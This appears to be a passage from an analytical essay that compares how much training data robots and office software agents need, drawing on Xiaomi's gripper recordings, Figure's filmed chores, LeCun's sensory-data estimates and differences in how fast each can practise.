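Robot developers usually blame a shortage of data. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but nobody had been recording hand movements in the same way. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes steering real robots by remote control as slow, expensive and limited by the number of machines, and says the resulting recordings cover too few tasks and places. Xiaomi avoided part of the problem by giving people handheld grippers with cameras, which record useful movements without a robot.

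The 170,000 years of reading that Gurevich and Blass quote from LeCun come to about 500 million hours. Xiaomi collected just over 100,000 hours of data with its grippers, about 5,000 times less, and about 7,200 hours with its own robots, nearly 70,000 times less. Some recent language models have trained on several times as much text as LeCun assumed, so the gap is now wider. An hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of packing bags, and these ratios show only how far robotics is from having as much data as the internet provides for language models.

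Figure is trying to build a dataset for training robots by paying people to film themselves doing chores. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, says 115,000 people take part each week and together upload about 55 minutes of recordings every second, while 腾讯科技 gives 35 minutes. These rates amount to 50,000 to 80,000 hours a day, which would pass Xiaomi's total within two days. At a constant rate, Figure would need 17 to 27 years to reach 500 million hours. Film of a person's hands is also less useful than a robot's own recordings, because it doesn't show how hard the fingers press.

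Experiments support the idea that data is the main obstacle. Without the filmed chores, Figure's success rate was 9% instead of 56%. That comparison is a little flattering, because the weaker model started from random numbers and had no pretraining of any kind. Xiaomi's is fairer, since even its weakest version began from a model that understood images and language:

| Hours of gripper recordings in pretraining | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
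|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

All four versions then had the same further training on robots. The last doubling added six points. If every later doubling did the same, reaching a 95% success rate on these four chores would take about 200,000 hours of data, a tiny fraction of the text total. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the last few points usually take more data than the earlier ones. Still, robots may not need nearly as much data as the internet holds to become useful at a limited list of chores.

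The result favours the text-and-feedback account, because putting shoes away is an equally old skill in every row of the table. But LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, fewer than the 20,000 in the bottom row. Most four-year-olds can put shoes on a rack in an unfamiliar house, and they have spent very few of those hours on shoes. A child must start with something the robot lacks, whether a better way of learning, as Erdil would say, or useful wiring at birth, as Zador would. This is the best evidence that evolution still matters to the explanation.

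### Do the senses teach more than books?

LeCun used the same 16,000 hours to argue that language models were missing most of what there is to learn. He estimated that a child's eyes take in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes in that time, or some 17 million a second, which is about fifty times the 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes in a model's training text. He concluded that people get most of their knowledge from observing and interacting with the world, and that language models lacked an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. If he is right, robots and office agents share a problem, because both need a model of the world that text can't supply.

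An obvious objection to LeCun's comparison is that bytes do not measure knowledge. Two successive views of a kitchen are almost identical, whereas a sentence is a summary that somebody thought worth writing down. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2024 that people take in about a billion bits a second but think and act at only about ten. At that rate, 16,000 hours amount to roughly 70 million bytes, far less than the text. That figure surely underestimates what a child learns without noticing, but it shows how much the comparison depends on what one counts. Children born blind also miss nearly all of LeCun's 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, yet they learn to talk, reason and plan.

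Since 2024, models with no body have proved major theorems and finished long software projects, which is evidence against the broader part of LeCun's claim. His argument is stronger for robots, because no amount of text can fully convey how a damp towel pulls when it is handled. He would also have expected robots to improve when trained on filmed chores, as they have.

### Do office agents fail for the same reasons?

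In 2024, robots and office agents both had too few recorded actions to train on, whether movements for robots or clicks for agents. Both can also make irreversible mistakes. Rivière and Denain note that timing makes errors in cooking unrecoverable, and an office agent can't take back an email that a customer has read.

Software agents can practice much faster than robots. Suppose a robot works 20 hours a day and needs three minutes for each attempt at a chore, including the time for someone to put everything back. It makes 400 attempts a day, so 10,000 attempts take 25 days. A thousand copies of a software agent can make 10,000 attempts at a one-hour task in ten hours, starting each attempt from an identical copy of the files. This difference could be enough to explain why coding agents became dependable while robots were still dropping things, whether or not the evolutionary age of the skills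 matters.

Physical tasks can also offer plentiful practice when they are easy to simulate. If Figure's 200,000 simulated environments run at normal speed, they provide 55 hours of practice every second, and balance and walking are among the things robots now do well. Damp cloth and crowded drawers are harder to simulate. Office tasks also vary in how easily they can be simulated, since it is easier to copy a program than to reproduce a long-standing customer.

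The remaining failures are less alike. Robots fail because they can't reliably carry out a plain instruction, and anyone can see at a glance whether a robot has made the bed. The best agents of late 2026 can carry out long series of instructions and are weakest where it takes months to learn whether a decision was right. More recordings and practice should therefore help robots a good deal, but would help agents much less until someone can score their decisions. The freeway incidents come closest to an agent's trouble with judgement, since the cars could drive well and may have misread what the situation required. But an engineer watching the recording could say within seconds what the car should have done.
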